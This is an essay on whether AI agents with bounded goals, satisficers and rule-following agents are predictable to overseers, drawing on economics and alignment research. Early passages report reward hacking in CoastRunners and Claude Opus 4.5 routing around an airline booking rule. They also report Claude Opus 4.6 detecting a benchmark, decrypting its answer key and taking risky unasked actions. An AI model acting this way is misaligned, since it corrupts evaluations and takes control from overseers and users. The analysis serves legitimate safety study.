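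OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned by trial and error to increase its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

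A forecast that the boat would score highly would have been right, but it would have been wrong to predict that the boat would finish the race, which was what the researchers cared about. So this case is also about a mistaken goal. DeepMind (2020) explained that the points for targets had made circling the best policy. Someone who had studied the layout of the targets might have predicted the circling, which fits the view that knowing a maximizer's goal and situation is enough to predict its behavior.

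More recent cases involve language models that carry out tasks. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as an airline's customer service agent. The airline did not allow changes to basic economy bookings, and the test's designers expected the model to refuse them. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card*, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, reports that the model found two ways around the rule. It cancelled the booking and made a new one, or it moved the passenger to a higher cabin class, which allowed changes, and then changed the flight.

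The customer got the new flight, but the model scored lower on the test. Anthropic's system card calls the two methods loopholes, while its announcement, quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), calls the upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)". An airline that wanted to sell upgrades might also consider it legitimate. The behaviour appeared without instruction and persisted across several versions of the model during training, so it was no longer hard to foresee after it first appeared. It stopped when the testers said that the policy was meant to block every route to a change.

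Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, produced a stranger case on BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure facts on the web. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), the model detected that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and decrypted the answers. It did this on two questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that it checked one decrypted answer with an ordinary web search and submitted the other directly.

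When Anthropic re-examined a version of the test in which several copies of the model worked together, it found 11 answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right. The *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* corrects the score from 86.81% to 86.57%, a change that anyone forecasting only the score would hardly have noticed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that the system card also warned that the model could be "overly agentic" in coding and computer use, taking risky actions without asking first. A user who checks only whether the task is finished could miss those actions.

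### Plans that are not on the list

The figure of 9.97 bits applies only if the overseer has a complete list of plans. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* covers agents for which people can't make such a list, because they can't think of everything the agent might do. An overseer could assign a 1% probability to "something not on the list". If the agent then did something unlisted, the surprise would be only 6.64 bits, but the overseer wouldn't have known what to guard against.

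In the *strong* form of uncontainability, the agent knows facts that people don't, and people would not recognize that its plan is good even if they saw it. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but could not tell from a sketch of an air conditioner that it would work.

### Known games, copies and weaker agents

Vinge's principle doesn't apply where people already know the best play. Any careful person can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can play it better. The exact move may still be uncertain when several are equally good. All nine opening moves lead to a draw under perfect play, so the first move can carry up to 3.17 bits of surprise even for an observer who knows the game completely. Arbital also warns that a program playing a simple game still runs on a computer in the real world. It might have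 options outside the rules, such as getting a message out and bribing a bystander to distract its opponent.

The principle also applies only to prediction without a machine. A reader of Arbital's article objected that a person could get Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculations on paper. That would take far too long, but an overseer with a second computer can run a copy, which will produce the same move if it receives the same position, settings and random numbers. In the purchasing example, an overseer who ran a copy first would know the plan before the company placed the order, and the 9.97 bits would fall to zero.

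Copying works less well for an agent that deals with the world over days or weeks. Its actions on Thursday may depend on how a supplier replies on Tuesday, and the overseer can only simulate the supplier. A capable model may also notice that a simulation is a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, and act differently. Even an overseer who has the plan may not see what is wrong with it. The order would list a supplier, a quantity and a date, but nothing in it would show that the price was a mistake.

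One can also trust a system because of its design, without predicting what it will do or running it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, calls this Vingean reflection and considers an agent that must trust its smarter future self. Standard decision theory can't express the problem because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Such an agent could not know that its future self will act rationally without also knowing exactly what its future self will do. The survey notes that the results so far cover only limited decision procedures, such as satisficers. Satisficers are a natural place to start because trusting one requires a guarantee that any option it accepts will meet the threshold, but doesn't require predicting which option it will accept.

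Systems without intelligence can also have predictable results and unpredictable actions. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C, which has a bounded goal. Anyone can predict the room's temperature, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. But the thermostat's actions are hard to predict for a different reason from Deep Blue's. Someone who knew the room's temperature from minute to minute could say exactly when the heating would come on, whereas an amateur can see the whole chessboard and still not know Deep Blue's next move.

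Less capable agents can be unpredictable in Deep Blue's way too. According to Arbital, an AI system that is less competent than people overall may still surprise them by searching among options they find hard to think about. Most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour may be of this kind. A good example is the racing boat, which had no abilities outside its game and found the lagoon by trial and error. This counts against Yampolskiy's suggested rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the agent and the person predicting it. It also means that an overseer can't make a system's methods predictable just by choosing a weaker one. A weak system that searches among unfamiliar options may use surprising methods and also miss its target.

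## The case that limited agents are predictable because they follow rules

An agent of modest ability can still surprise people if it searches widely, as the racing boat did. But in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), the economist Ronald Heiner argued that limited agents usually have good reason not to. He proposed that people are predictable because they often can't tell which action is best, so they fall back on simple rules that an observer can recognize.

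Economists often admit that real people don't maximize, but defend theories of maximizing by saying that people behave as if they did. Heiner thinks this gets the source of regularity in behaviour wrong. He expects a fully informed maximizer to respond to every change in its surroundings, which would make it extremely hard to predict. For example, someone who shops at the same supermarket every Saturday morning is easy to predict. A perfectly informed shopper would go to a different shop at a different hour each week, depending on that day's prices, traffic and stock, and a neighbour who didn't keep track of all these would see no pattern.

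### The reliability condition

Real agents make two kinds of mistake. They misread the situation, or they read it correctly and still choose the wrong action. Because of these mistakes, an agent can do better by giving up an action altogether, even one that is sometimes the best available. Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out Heiner's test for when to keep an action, which uses five quantities:

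- π is the probability that circumstances are right for the action.
- *r* is the probability that the agent takes the action when circumstances are right.
- *w* is the probability that the agent takes it when they are wrong.
- *g* is the gain from taking it when they are right.
- *ℓ* is the loss from taking it when they are wrong.

On average the action brings in π*rg* and costs (1 − π)*wℓ*, so it is worth keeping when the first amount is larger. Dividing both by π*wg* gives Heiner's *reliability condition*:

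*r*/*w* > (*ℓ*/*g*) × (1 − π)/π

The left side measures how well the agent tells right occasions from wrong ones. The right side is the loss-to-gain ratio multiplied by the odds against the circumstances being right.

Suppose a warehouse buyer can stockpile goods when she expects a shortage. Shortages come in 5% of weeks, so the odds against one are 19 to 1. Stockpiling before a shortage gains $10,000, and stockpiling at any other time loses $2,000, so the loss-to-gain ratio is 0.2. The right side of the condition is therefore 0.2 × 19, or 3.8. The buyer stockpiles before 60% of shortages but also in 20% of ordinary weeks, so her ratio is 60/20, or 3, which is too low. On average, stockpiling gains her $300 a week and loses her $380. She should stop stockpiling, even though she is three times as likely to do it when a shortage is coming as when one isn't.

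A more skilled buyer, who stockpiles before 90% of shortages and in 10% of ordinary weeks, has a ratio of 9 and gains $260 a week on average. But if shortages came only once in a thousand weeks, neither buyer should stockpile, because the required ratio would be about 200. This is why Heiner expects agents to leave out actions that help only in rare conditions. Heiner (1990) adds that imperfect agents tend to ignore relevant information even when it is free. For example, the first buyer's hunches about shortages contain some information, but she loses money by acting on them.

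Suppose an observer knows these figures but can't see shortages coming. If the first buyer has given up stockpiling, the observer can predict her choice with 0 bits of uncertainty. The skilled buyer stockpiles in 14% of weeks, which leaves 0.58 bits. A perfect buyer would stockpile in exactly the 5% of weeks before a shortage, which leaves 0.29 bits. So the perfect buyer is harder to predict than the one who follows a rule, as Heiner says, but easier to predict than the skilled buyer, whose false alarms are hard to predict too.

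The first buyer is the hardest to predict if she keeps following her hunches. She would stockpile in 22% of weeks, which leaves 0.76 bits of uncertainty. Limited ability therefore makes an agent predictable only if something leads it to drop the actions it uses badly. Langlois points out that the theory relies on selection to do this. Agents who keep too many actions do worse than their rivals, then lose resources or copy those rivals. Training might also lead an AI system to drop actions it uses badly, but only when training exposes and penalizes the mistakes.

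### Stable surroundings and confusing ones

An older idea in social science is that people form habits because their surroundings stay the same. Heiner seems to claim the opposite, that uncertainty produces habits. Langlois and Miceli (1991), in *Uncertainty, Flexibility, and the Origin of Predictable Behavior*, use a small model to show that both can be right.

A street vendor who decides each morning what to sell illustrates the model. Ice cream earns $300 on hot days and nothing on cold ones, and soup does the reverse. Sandwiches earn $200 in any weather. She can sell the same thing every day, or look at the sky and choose between ice cream and soup. The table shows what happens if half of all days are hot, with an observer's uncertainty in bits.

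| What the vendor does | Average earnings | Uncertainty about her choice | Uncertainty about her earnings | Uncertainty about her choice if the observer knows the weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sells ice cream | $150 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always sells sandwiches | $200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judges the weather, right 80% of the time | $240 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Judges the weather, always right | $300 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

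Like Deep Blue, the vendor who is always right has a certain result but an uncertain choice, because she keeps her earnings steady by changing what she sells whenever the weather changes. Langlois and Miceli connect this to the law of requisite variety from cybernetics, the study of control systems. Under this law, an agent can keep its results constant only if its actions vary at least as much as the disturbances it has to counter. The sandwich vendor doesn't have to vary her choice, because she sells something the weather doesn't affect. Both her choice and her earnings are certain, but she earns $100 a day less than she would with perfect judgement.

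The last column shows how much of Heiner's disagreement with the first view depends on what the observer knows. The perfect vendor looks erratic to an observer who can't see the weather, but to one who can, she is as predictable as the vendor who always sells sandwiches. Only the vendor with good but imperfect judgement remains uncertain for both observers, because neither can tell when she will misjudge the weather.

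The best strategy depends on the weather and on how well she judges it. Suppose she is right 80% of the time. If 90% of days are hot, she should sell ice cream every day, for an average of $270. If 70% are hot, ice cream would earn only $210, so she should trust her judgement and earn $240. If the weather becomes evenly mixed and so confusing that she is right only 60% of the time, her judgement earns $180, and she should switch to sandwiches. She is predictable in steady weather, less predictable in changeable weather, and predictable again in very confusing weather. Langlois and Miceli consider this the most plausible pattern.

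This depends on her judgement getting worse as the weather becomes more mixed. If she were still right 80% of the time, she would have no reason to stop using it. More uncertainty also does not always make behaviour more predictable. Langlois and Miceli also show that as its surroundings become more volatile, an agent can switch from its judgement to a rule and back again, if its judgement gets worse quickly at first and then levels off.

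Another objection concerns the reliability condition itself. Heiner treats π, the chance that circumstances are right for an action, as depending only on the surroundings. In *Predictable behavior*, a comment on Heiner's paper, Bookstaber and Langsam (1985) argue that it should also depend on the agent's perception. If they are right, worse perception changes both sides of the condition at once, so it is no longer obvious that the agent should drop the action.

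Kaen and Rosenman (1986), in *Predictable Behavior in Financial Markets*, applied Heiner's hypothesis to financial markets and reported some evidence for it. But orderly markets are weak evidence that individual traders follow rules, because a market can be orderly even when its traders act at random.

### Random shoppers and random traders

Gary Becker made this argument about shoppers in 1962. People buy less of something when its price rises, and economists usually explain this by assuming that shoppers maximize. As *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) explains, Becker replied that a price rise also makes some purchases unaffordable, so total demand should fall even if the shoppers aren't rational.

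Suppose 10,000 households each have $60 to spend on apples and bread, and each independently spends a random share on apples, with every share equally likely. At $1 an apple, a household may buy any number up to 60, and the average is 30. At $2 an apple, no household can afford more than 30, and the average is 15. An observer can predict very little about what one household will buy, but the total will usually be within about 1% of 300,000 apples at the lower price and 150,000 at the higher one.

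Becker, quoted by Murray in the newsletter *Fresh Economic Thinking*, attributes falling demand to "a general principle which includes a wide class of irrational behavior as well". Falling demand therefore can't show that shoppers maximize.

The total is predictable only because the households choose independently, so their random choices mostly cancel out. If 10,000 purchasing agents all ran on the same AI model, they might make the same odd choice on the same day, and those choices would not cancel out. Becker's argument also needs a constraint that removes options. Econlib, an economics website, points out that the argument doesn't cover a cost that leaves every option available. For example, a spending cap limits even an agent that chooses at random, but a penalty for overspending has no effect on an agent that ignores penalties. The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not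 removed rationality from markets, because prices settle where supply meets demand only if someone acts purposefully instead of simply accepting the going price.

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder put random traders into a simulated market where the traders set the prices. Ladley (2012) describes the experiment in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Each market had 12 traders, some buying and some selling an unnamed commodity. Each buyer knew what a unit was worth to them, and each seller knew what a unit cost them, but nobody knew anyone else's figures. Buyers could announce bids and sellers could announce offers at any time. When a bid and an offer met or crossed, the two traded at whichever price came first, and the trade cancelled all other bids and offers.

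Gode and Sunder compared three kinds of trader under five patterns of supply and demand. The first were graduate business students, who traded for four minutes at a time. The second were computer programs that named random whole-number prices between 1 and 200. They had no memory or strategy and used no information about the market. The third were the same programs, except that they could not name a price at which they would lose money.

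The researchers measured efficiency, meaning the traders' total gains as a share of the maximum possible. Suppose one buyer values a unit at 120 and another at 90, while one seller has a cost of 80 and another 110. If the first buyer trades with the first seller, they gain 40 in total, whatever the price, and this is the most the group can gain. If the first buyer instead trades with the second seller, and the second buyer with the first seller, each trade gains 10. The total is then 20 out of a possible 40, an efficiency of 50%, although nobody has lost money.

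The students' markets and those of the random programs that couldn't trade at a loss both reached close to 99% efficiency. Markets of unrestricted programs reached about 90% at best. A single restriction therefore brought random traders up to the students' level. Someone who knew about the restriction could have predicted the total gains well without knowing anything about strategy.

The result was different for individual prices. Sunder (2023) writes in *The importance of structural rationality* that some market outcomes depend on the traders' intelligence and others do not. Gode and Sunder thought prices did not depend on it, and reported that they converged toward the level where supply meets demand. Gjerstad and Shachat (2021) reply in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that prices did not converge. They find that in a typical trading period, prices had a standard deviation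 of 8.53 with restricted random traders and 1.70 with people.

Gjerstad and Shachat also report results for programs that estimate from past trades how likely a bid or offer is to be accepted, then choose the one with the highest expected gain. With these programs the standard deviation was 1.74, almost the same as for people. So the restriction was enough to make total gains predictable, but making prices predictable took some learning and optimizing.

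They also object to the claim that the market imposed the restriction. A market's organizers can stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have, but they can't stop her from bidding more than the goods are worth to her, because they don't know how much she values them. The restriction is an assumption that traders refuse deals that would leave them worse off, which is a modest kind of rationality. An overseer who relies on it therefore depends on the agent's rationality rather than the market's rules.

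Efficiency still depends on the market's rules. In Gode and Sunder's market, every trade cancelled the standing bids and offers, so traders kept getting new chances to trade. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that without these chances in its model, refusing bad deals is no longer enough for high efficiency, and learning helps a lot.

Random trading programs have had some success at predicting people's behavior. In experiments with human traders, a price ceiling above the going price made a difference, although standard theory implies that it should not. Ladley reports that Gode and Sunder later reproduced five of seven such effects with random programs. However, a ceiling did not affect people's prices if the experimenters introduced it after the market had settled, when the traders had had time to learn. In another study Ladley reviews, Cason and Friedman compared student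 traders with a random model, a model with limited rationality and a fully rational one. The random model predicted the order of trades and the results of inexperienced traders well, but each of the other two did better on something else. None of the three adequately explained how prices formed.

Vanberg (2007), in *Rational Choice, Preferences over Actions and Rule-Following Behavior*, distinguishes the claim that traders act as maximizers from the claim that markets work as if their traders were maximizers. The experiments with random traders support only the second claim. Someone overseeing a single purchasing agent cannot average over many agents, and so needs something closer to Heiner's theory, in which each agent behaves regularly on its own.

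### What an observer of rules has to know

According to Simon, the only thing about a fully rational agent that affects its behaviour is its goals. To predict a limited agent, an observer must also know which situations it can tell apart and what it does in each. One warehouse buyer may reorder when stock falls below 100 crates, another every Friday, and a third whenever the manager complains. A colleague who knows a buyer's rule can predict that buyer perfectly. Experiments can test how quickly strangers learn such rules, for instance by having them play games with partners who follow them.

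Shared institutions reduce the need to learn each agent's rule separately. Langlois gives the example of driving on the right, a rule that makes millions of strangers predictable to one another. Such a rule makes other actions less likely but not impossible. Langlois notes that drivers can still use the left, and will do so to avoid an obstruction.

A small change in the environment can also make an agent switch rules suddenly. Suppose the street vendor reads the weather correctly 60% of the time, and 68% of days are hot. She does best to sell ice cream every day, for an average of $204. If the share of hot days falls to 65%, ice cream earns $195 and she should switch permanently to sandwiches. An observer who had watched her sell ice cream all summer, and gave it a 99% chance the next day, would get at least 6.64 bits of surprise when she sold sandwiches instead.

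In other cases the agent keeps to its rule when it shouldn't. The buyer who has given up stockpiling will run out of goods in every shortage. Heiner interprets businesses' slow response to infrequent shocks in the same way. An overseer who knows the rule can foresee this failure and keep a reserve, but one who has only seen ordinary weeks may mistake the buyer's regularity for competence.

Some rules call for varied behaviour. Langlois and Miceli suggest that the option in their model that pays the same in any weather could also represent buying a weather forecast. The vendor might spend $100 every morning on a perfect forecast and then sell whatever suits the day. She would still earn $200, and her rule would be just as simple as always selling sandwiches, but her stock would change with the weather.

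A system can also be less regular than its parts. Heiner argues that organizations can develop complex behaviour because their lower levels are predictable. A company that builds a purchasing system from many simple programs can't assume that the system will be as easy to predict as each program.

The largest difficulty for an overseer is that this kind of predictability can disappear when an agent improves. Suppose half of all days are hot, and the vendor always sells sandwiches because she is right about the weather only 60% of the time, not because her goal is bounded. A better thermometer raises her accuracy to 70%. Following her judgement now earns $210 a day, so she stops selling sandwiches, and uncertainty about her stock rises from 0 bits to 1 bit for an observer who can't see the weather.

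## The case that a bounded goal leaves too many actions open

The street vendor was easy to predict only while she judged the weather badly. A bounded goal seems to be a more lasting source of predictability, because it stays bounded however capable the agent becomes. Critics reply that there may be too many ways to meet such a goal to predict which one the agent will choose.

Suppose the company tells its purchasing agent only to meet the profit target, and 400 of the 1,000 plans would meet it. For now, we assume that every plan's result is certain. A satisficer will accept any of the 400. A maximizer whose bounded goal is to meet the target will also accept any of them, because they tie for best.

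An overseer who can identify these 400 plans still has to predict which one the agent will pick. If the agent is equally likely to take any of them, its choice carries 8.64 bits of surprise, only 1.32 bits less than for the human-like buyer. If the agent takes the first acceptable plan in an order the overseer knows, the surprise is 0 bits.

An overseer who doesn't know the agent's rule for choosing among acceptable plans is worse off than the figure of 8.64 bits suggests, because the goal is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 that the agent takes a particular plan. Suppose one of the 400 plans exploits the pricing error. An agent that picks evenly takes that plan once in 400 orders on average, two and a half times as often as the human-like buyer. Over a thousand orders, the chance that it takes the plan at least once is 92%, compared with 63% for the human-like buyer. An agent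 that searches in a fixed order will take the plan every time if it comes first, and never if any other acceptable plan comes earlier.

### The order of search

Simon saw this difficulty in 1955. A chess player who finds a move that forces checkmate usually plays it without looking for another. If several moves force checkmate, Simon thought it very hard to predict which one the player will choose, because there is no theory of which move the player will examine first. Someone selling a house is easier to predict, because the offers arrive in a definite order.

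Simon also suggested that an agent raises its threshold when it easily finds satisfactory options, which would make its choice nearly unique. If the purchasing agent's target rose until only ten plans met it, the uncertainty would fall to 3.32 bits. If only one plan met it, the uncertainty would be zero, but the agent would then choose the plan with the pricing error, just as a profit maximizer would. In the model in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), an agent whose threshold is too high keeps exploring without ever settling on an option.

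A satisficer's choices may not reveal how it searches. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, consider an agent that examines options in a random order and takes the first that is good enough, or the best one if none is. Suppose A and B are good enough and C is not. The agent never takes C, and it takes whichever of A and B it finds first. In their example, it finds A before B with probability 3/8, so it takes A three times in eight and B the other five.

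They prove that if the search order is unrestricted and can vary between sets of options, every possible record of choices is consistent with satisficing. Any record can be explained by supposing that all the options were good enough and that the agent came across its chosen option first in each set. So learning that an agent is a satisficer doesn't rule out any pattern of choices unless we also know something about how it searches.

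We can again make predictions about a satisficer if every option has some chance of being examined first. The agent's choices then vary only among good-enough options, and it must sometimes choose each of these from every set that contains it. An agent that picks evenly between B and C, but never picks B when A is available, can't be a satisficer of this kind. With enough records, an overseer could work out which options the agent finds acceptable, though not which of them it will choose next. Aguiar and colleagues note that a maximizer that breaks ties at random among several equally good best options would produce the same choices. Some experimenters have therefore recorded the search itself, for example from people's browsing histories. An overseer could do the same with a software agent that logs each option it examines.

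### How a satisficer can end up maximizing

When results are uncertain, the 400 plans are no longer equal to a maximizer with a bounded goal, because some are more likely to succeed. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI system that scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Like the warehouse system that kept recounting its crates, it gains from any increase in its chance of success. If for every plan there is a better one that takes slightly more energy, the system will use all the energy it can get. It might turn all the matter within reach into pink cars if this made it slightly more certain that one car was pink. An overseer who predicted only that there would be a pink car would be right, but would have failed to predict almost all of the system's important effects.

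A satisficer avoids this pressure by accepting any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. It may paint one car and stop. But a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes, however extreme its methods, because the threshold doesn't limit how much effort a plan can involve.

One way to meet a bounded goal is to build a maximizer. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a maximizer does at least as well by a given measure as a satisficer in the same position. So if a satisficer has a plan that meets its threshold, it can also meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer of the same measure. This may be easier than carrying out the original plan if that plan is complicated and the satisficer can easily rewrite itself.

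The title is stronger than this argument supports. Several readers objected that a satisficer that can already meet its threshold has no reason either to become a maximizer or to avoid becoming one. Another reader gave an example of a satisficer that does have a reason to become one. Sally needs an expected prize of nine paperclips. On a game show she tosses a coin, and if she loses she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, or ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, which is too low. A maximizer would hold out for the ten, which raises the expected prize to nine, so before the toss Sally can meet her threshold only by becoming a maximizer.

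Someone else replied that Sally could choose a whole strategy in advance instead of deciding move by move. She could then plan to refuse the nine without needing to rewrite herself, but she would still do exactly what a maximizer does.

The overseer's list of 400 plans is therefore incomplete, because the satisficer could also meet the target by handing the order to profit-maximizing software. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance of this, and that otherwise the satisficer is equally likely to pick any of the 400 plans. The maximizer is certain to choose the plan with the pricing error, so the probability of that plan rises from 0.25% to about 1.25%.

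A satisficer lacks a property called reflective stability. The online entry *reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can build a successor or change its own code, it will only build a successor that thinks similarly in that respect. A paperclip maximizer is stable in this sense because it only tries to build other paperclip maximizers. A satisficer will approve of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximizer.

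Arbital adds that an agent doesn't need to rewrite itself completely for this to happen. At many points in its reasoning, taking the highest-ranked solution may be as easy as taking a random good one. A quantilizer is meant to do better because it is not equally willing to replace itself with a maximizer.

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) calculate how much a slightly suboptimal agent can lose by modifying itself. The agent scores between 0 and 1 at each step, and each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before. At the start, its expected total is within ε of the best possible. If a change to its code ruins its behaviour at step *t*, discounting multiplies the loss by γ^(*t*−1), so the change barely lowers that total when *t* is large. Its expected loss from step *t* onward can therefore be as large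 as ε/γ^(*t*−1), up to the maximum possible loss of 1/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss passes 1 at step 45 and reaches the maximum of 10 at step 67. An overseer who found the agent nearly optimal at its first step could guarantee nothing about its performance by step 67. Tětek and colleagues find no such decline in agents that optimize perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs or goals, because those agents never approve a change that looks worse to them. This worst-case result assumes that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that nobody corrects it, so it doesn't show that a typical agent would deteriorate.

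### Noisy choice

A plain satisficer makes no distinction between acceptable options. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe an agent that takes better options more often without always taking the best. If *Q*(*x*) is the probability of option *x* under the base distribution and *U*(*x*) is its value, or utility, the agent takes it with probability

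*P*(*x*) = *Q*(*x*) exp(β*U*(*x*)) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the sum of *Q*(*x*) exp(β*U*(*x*)) over all the options, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. β sets how strongly the agent favors options with higher value. At β = 0 the agent copies the base distribution, and as β grows it approaches a maximizer.

An agent can produce exactly these probabilities by a kind of satisficing. It draws an option at random from the base distribution and accepts it with probability exp(β(*U*(*x*) − *U\**)), where *U\** is the highest value available. If it doesn't accept, it draws again. Suppose three options have equal base probabilities and are worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. At β = 10, the agent accepts the first option every time it draws it, the second 37% of the time and the third 0.7% of the time. It stops after 2.2 draws on average, and chooses the first option 73% of the time, the second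 27% and the third 0.5%.

This agent still resembles a satisficer, but an overseer who knows β, the base distribution and the values can calculate the probability of each option. The entropy of the choice is 1.58 bits at β = 0, 0.88 bits at β = 10, and almost zero at β = 100.

Suppose the overseer believes the second option is worth 0.9, but it is really worth 1.05. A maximizer switches to it completely. The agent with β = 10 changes less, and its probability of choosing the second option rises from 27% to 62%. The table compares this overseer with one who has the right values.

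| Agent | Average surprise if the overseer's values are right | Average surprise if the second option is really worth 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| β = 10 | 0.88 bits | 1.37 bits |
| β = 100 | under 0.001 bits | 14.3 bits |
| Maximizer | 0 bits | infinite |

Noise therefore makes a well-informed overseer's forecasts worse, but it limits the damage when the overseer is misinformed. This protection mostly helps overconfident overseers, since noise is most useful against mistakes they haven't thought of, such as the pricing error. If the overseer recognizes a 10% chance that the second option is worth 1.05, and forecasts accordingly, the maximizer's choice carries 0.47 bits of uncertainty and the noisy agent's carries 0.93. In this example, an overseer who allows for the right amount of error always predicts the maximizer better than the noisy agent.

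Even then, the overseer needs to know β fairly well. Suppose the plan with the pricing error is worth 1.0 and each of the other 999 plans is worth 0.5. The agent takes the plan with the error 0.1% of the time at β = 0, 13% at β = 10 and 96% at β = 20. An overseer who watches the agent at a low β and then installs a version with twice the β could find that a rare action has become the usual one.

An agent that searched its options in a fixed order, rather than a noisy one, would be easier to predict. Ortega and colleagues point out that anyone who could rearrange the options could also exploit it more easily. A supplier who knew the order, for example, could put a poor but acceptable offer where the agent looks first.

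### Using the freedom to make an agent predictable

Some designers see it as an advantage that a bounded goal leaves many actions open. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, starts from the observation that usually only one policy, or very few, will maximize a given score. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation. Far more policies will meet a target, so designers can choose among them on other grounds, including how easy they are to predict.

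The project gives its agents *aspirations*, which are goals in the form of limits on expected results. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. In the simplest case, the agent must make the expected total of a single quantity equal to a target. A satisficer would accept any amount above the target, but this agent must also avoid overshooting it.

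The agent first uses a model of its surroundings to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach after each action. It can attain any target between these two totals. One crude method is to choose at random between the policy with the highest total and the one with the lowest, using odds that give the right average. SatisfIA warns that an agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate might then choose between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

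The project's algorithm instead picks two less extreme actions, one aimed at or below the target and one aimed at or above it. It randomizes between them so that the average equals the target, observes the result, sets a new target for the next step and repeats. The researchers prove that if the model is correct and the target is attainable, the expected total equals the target.

But an agent can meet its target on average and still miss it every time. In the project's shopping example, a market sells apples in packs of three, and the agent can buy one pack or two. If its target is five apples, it can buy two packs with probability 2/3 and one pack with probability 1/3. The average is five, but the agent always gets three or six, which leaves the overseer with 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. A target also doesn't rule out the plan with the pricing error. If that plan earned $50,000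 and another earned nothing, an agent with a target of $10,000 could choose the first with probability 20% and the second with probability 80%.

To choose among acceptable policies, Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the variance of the total low, which would count against a gamble between $50,000 and nothing. They also propose a measure called *disordering potential*, the highest entropy the agent could give the future course of events if it tried. When every action has one certain result, this is the logarithm of the number of courses events could still take. A plan that leaves 8 possible courses has a disordering potential of 3 bits, and one that leaves 1,024 has 10 bits. If the model of the agent's surroundings is right, a low disordering potential limits how uncertain an overseer can be about what follows, even if the agent malfunctions.

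Another suggestion is for the agent to stay close to a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do similar tasks. The researchers measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an overseer uses the default policy as a forecast, the average surprise is the entropy of the agent's choices plus this divergence. For a purchasing agent that picks evenly from the 400 acceptable plans, the entropy is 8.64 bits and the divergence from the human pattern is 1.32 bits. Their sum is the 9.97 bits of the human-like buyer, allowing for rounding. An agent that kept to a few common human plans would diverge more from the full human pattern, but an overseer who knew which plans they were could predict it much better.

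Dima and colleagues don't want the agent to follow any of these criteria strictly, because a measure of safety may contain a mistake that a strict minimizer would exploit. An Arbital article raises a similar concern about an agent that tries as hard as it can to reduce its side effects. The researchers therefore propose a "softmin" rule, the formula for noisy choice with penalties in place of values. Under this rule, the agent is more likely, but not certain, to choose actions with lower penalties.

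Suppose 20 of the 400 acceptable plans are routine and carry no penalty, while the other 380, including the one with the pricing error, carry a penalty of 1. At β = 5, the agent takes a routine plan 89% of the time. The uncertainty about its plan falls from 8.64 bits to 5.31, and the chance that it takes the plan with the pricing error falls from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 3,300. A fixed rule for choosing among the routine plans would remove the uncertainty, but the prediction would then depend entirely on that rule.

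A simple rule for choosing among the actions a bounded goal leaves open can lead to the extreme actions it was meant to avoid. SatisfIA describes an agent that must have 14 apples at the end of a week and can harvest or eat at most six a day. The researchers tried two similar rules for avoiding extreme actions. The first kept the agent's targets near the middle of what was still attainable, and the agent harvested the maximum on each of the first two days. The second kept each day's harvest moderate, and the agent did nothing for four days and then had to harvest the maximum on the last two. The researchers think both rules failed because they looked only one step ahead, and have moved to measures that take later actions into account.

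These designs also depend on a decision rule that programmers write themselves, separate from the agent's model of the world. That excludes systems that consist of a single large neural network, so experiments would have to test whether language models keep to bounded goals. The project has not yet addressed the problem Armstrong raised, that an agent with an aspiration might meet its target by getting another agent to maximize. The researchers say that a rule against this is beyond their present scope.

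## The case that overseers need limits on behaviour more than forecasts

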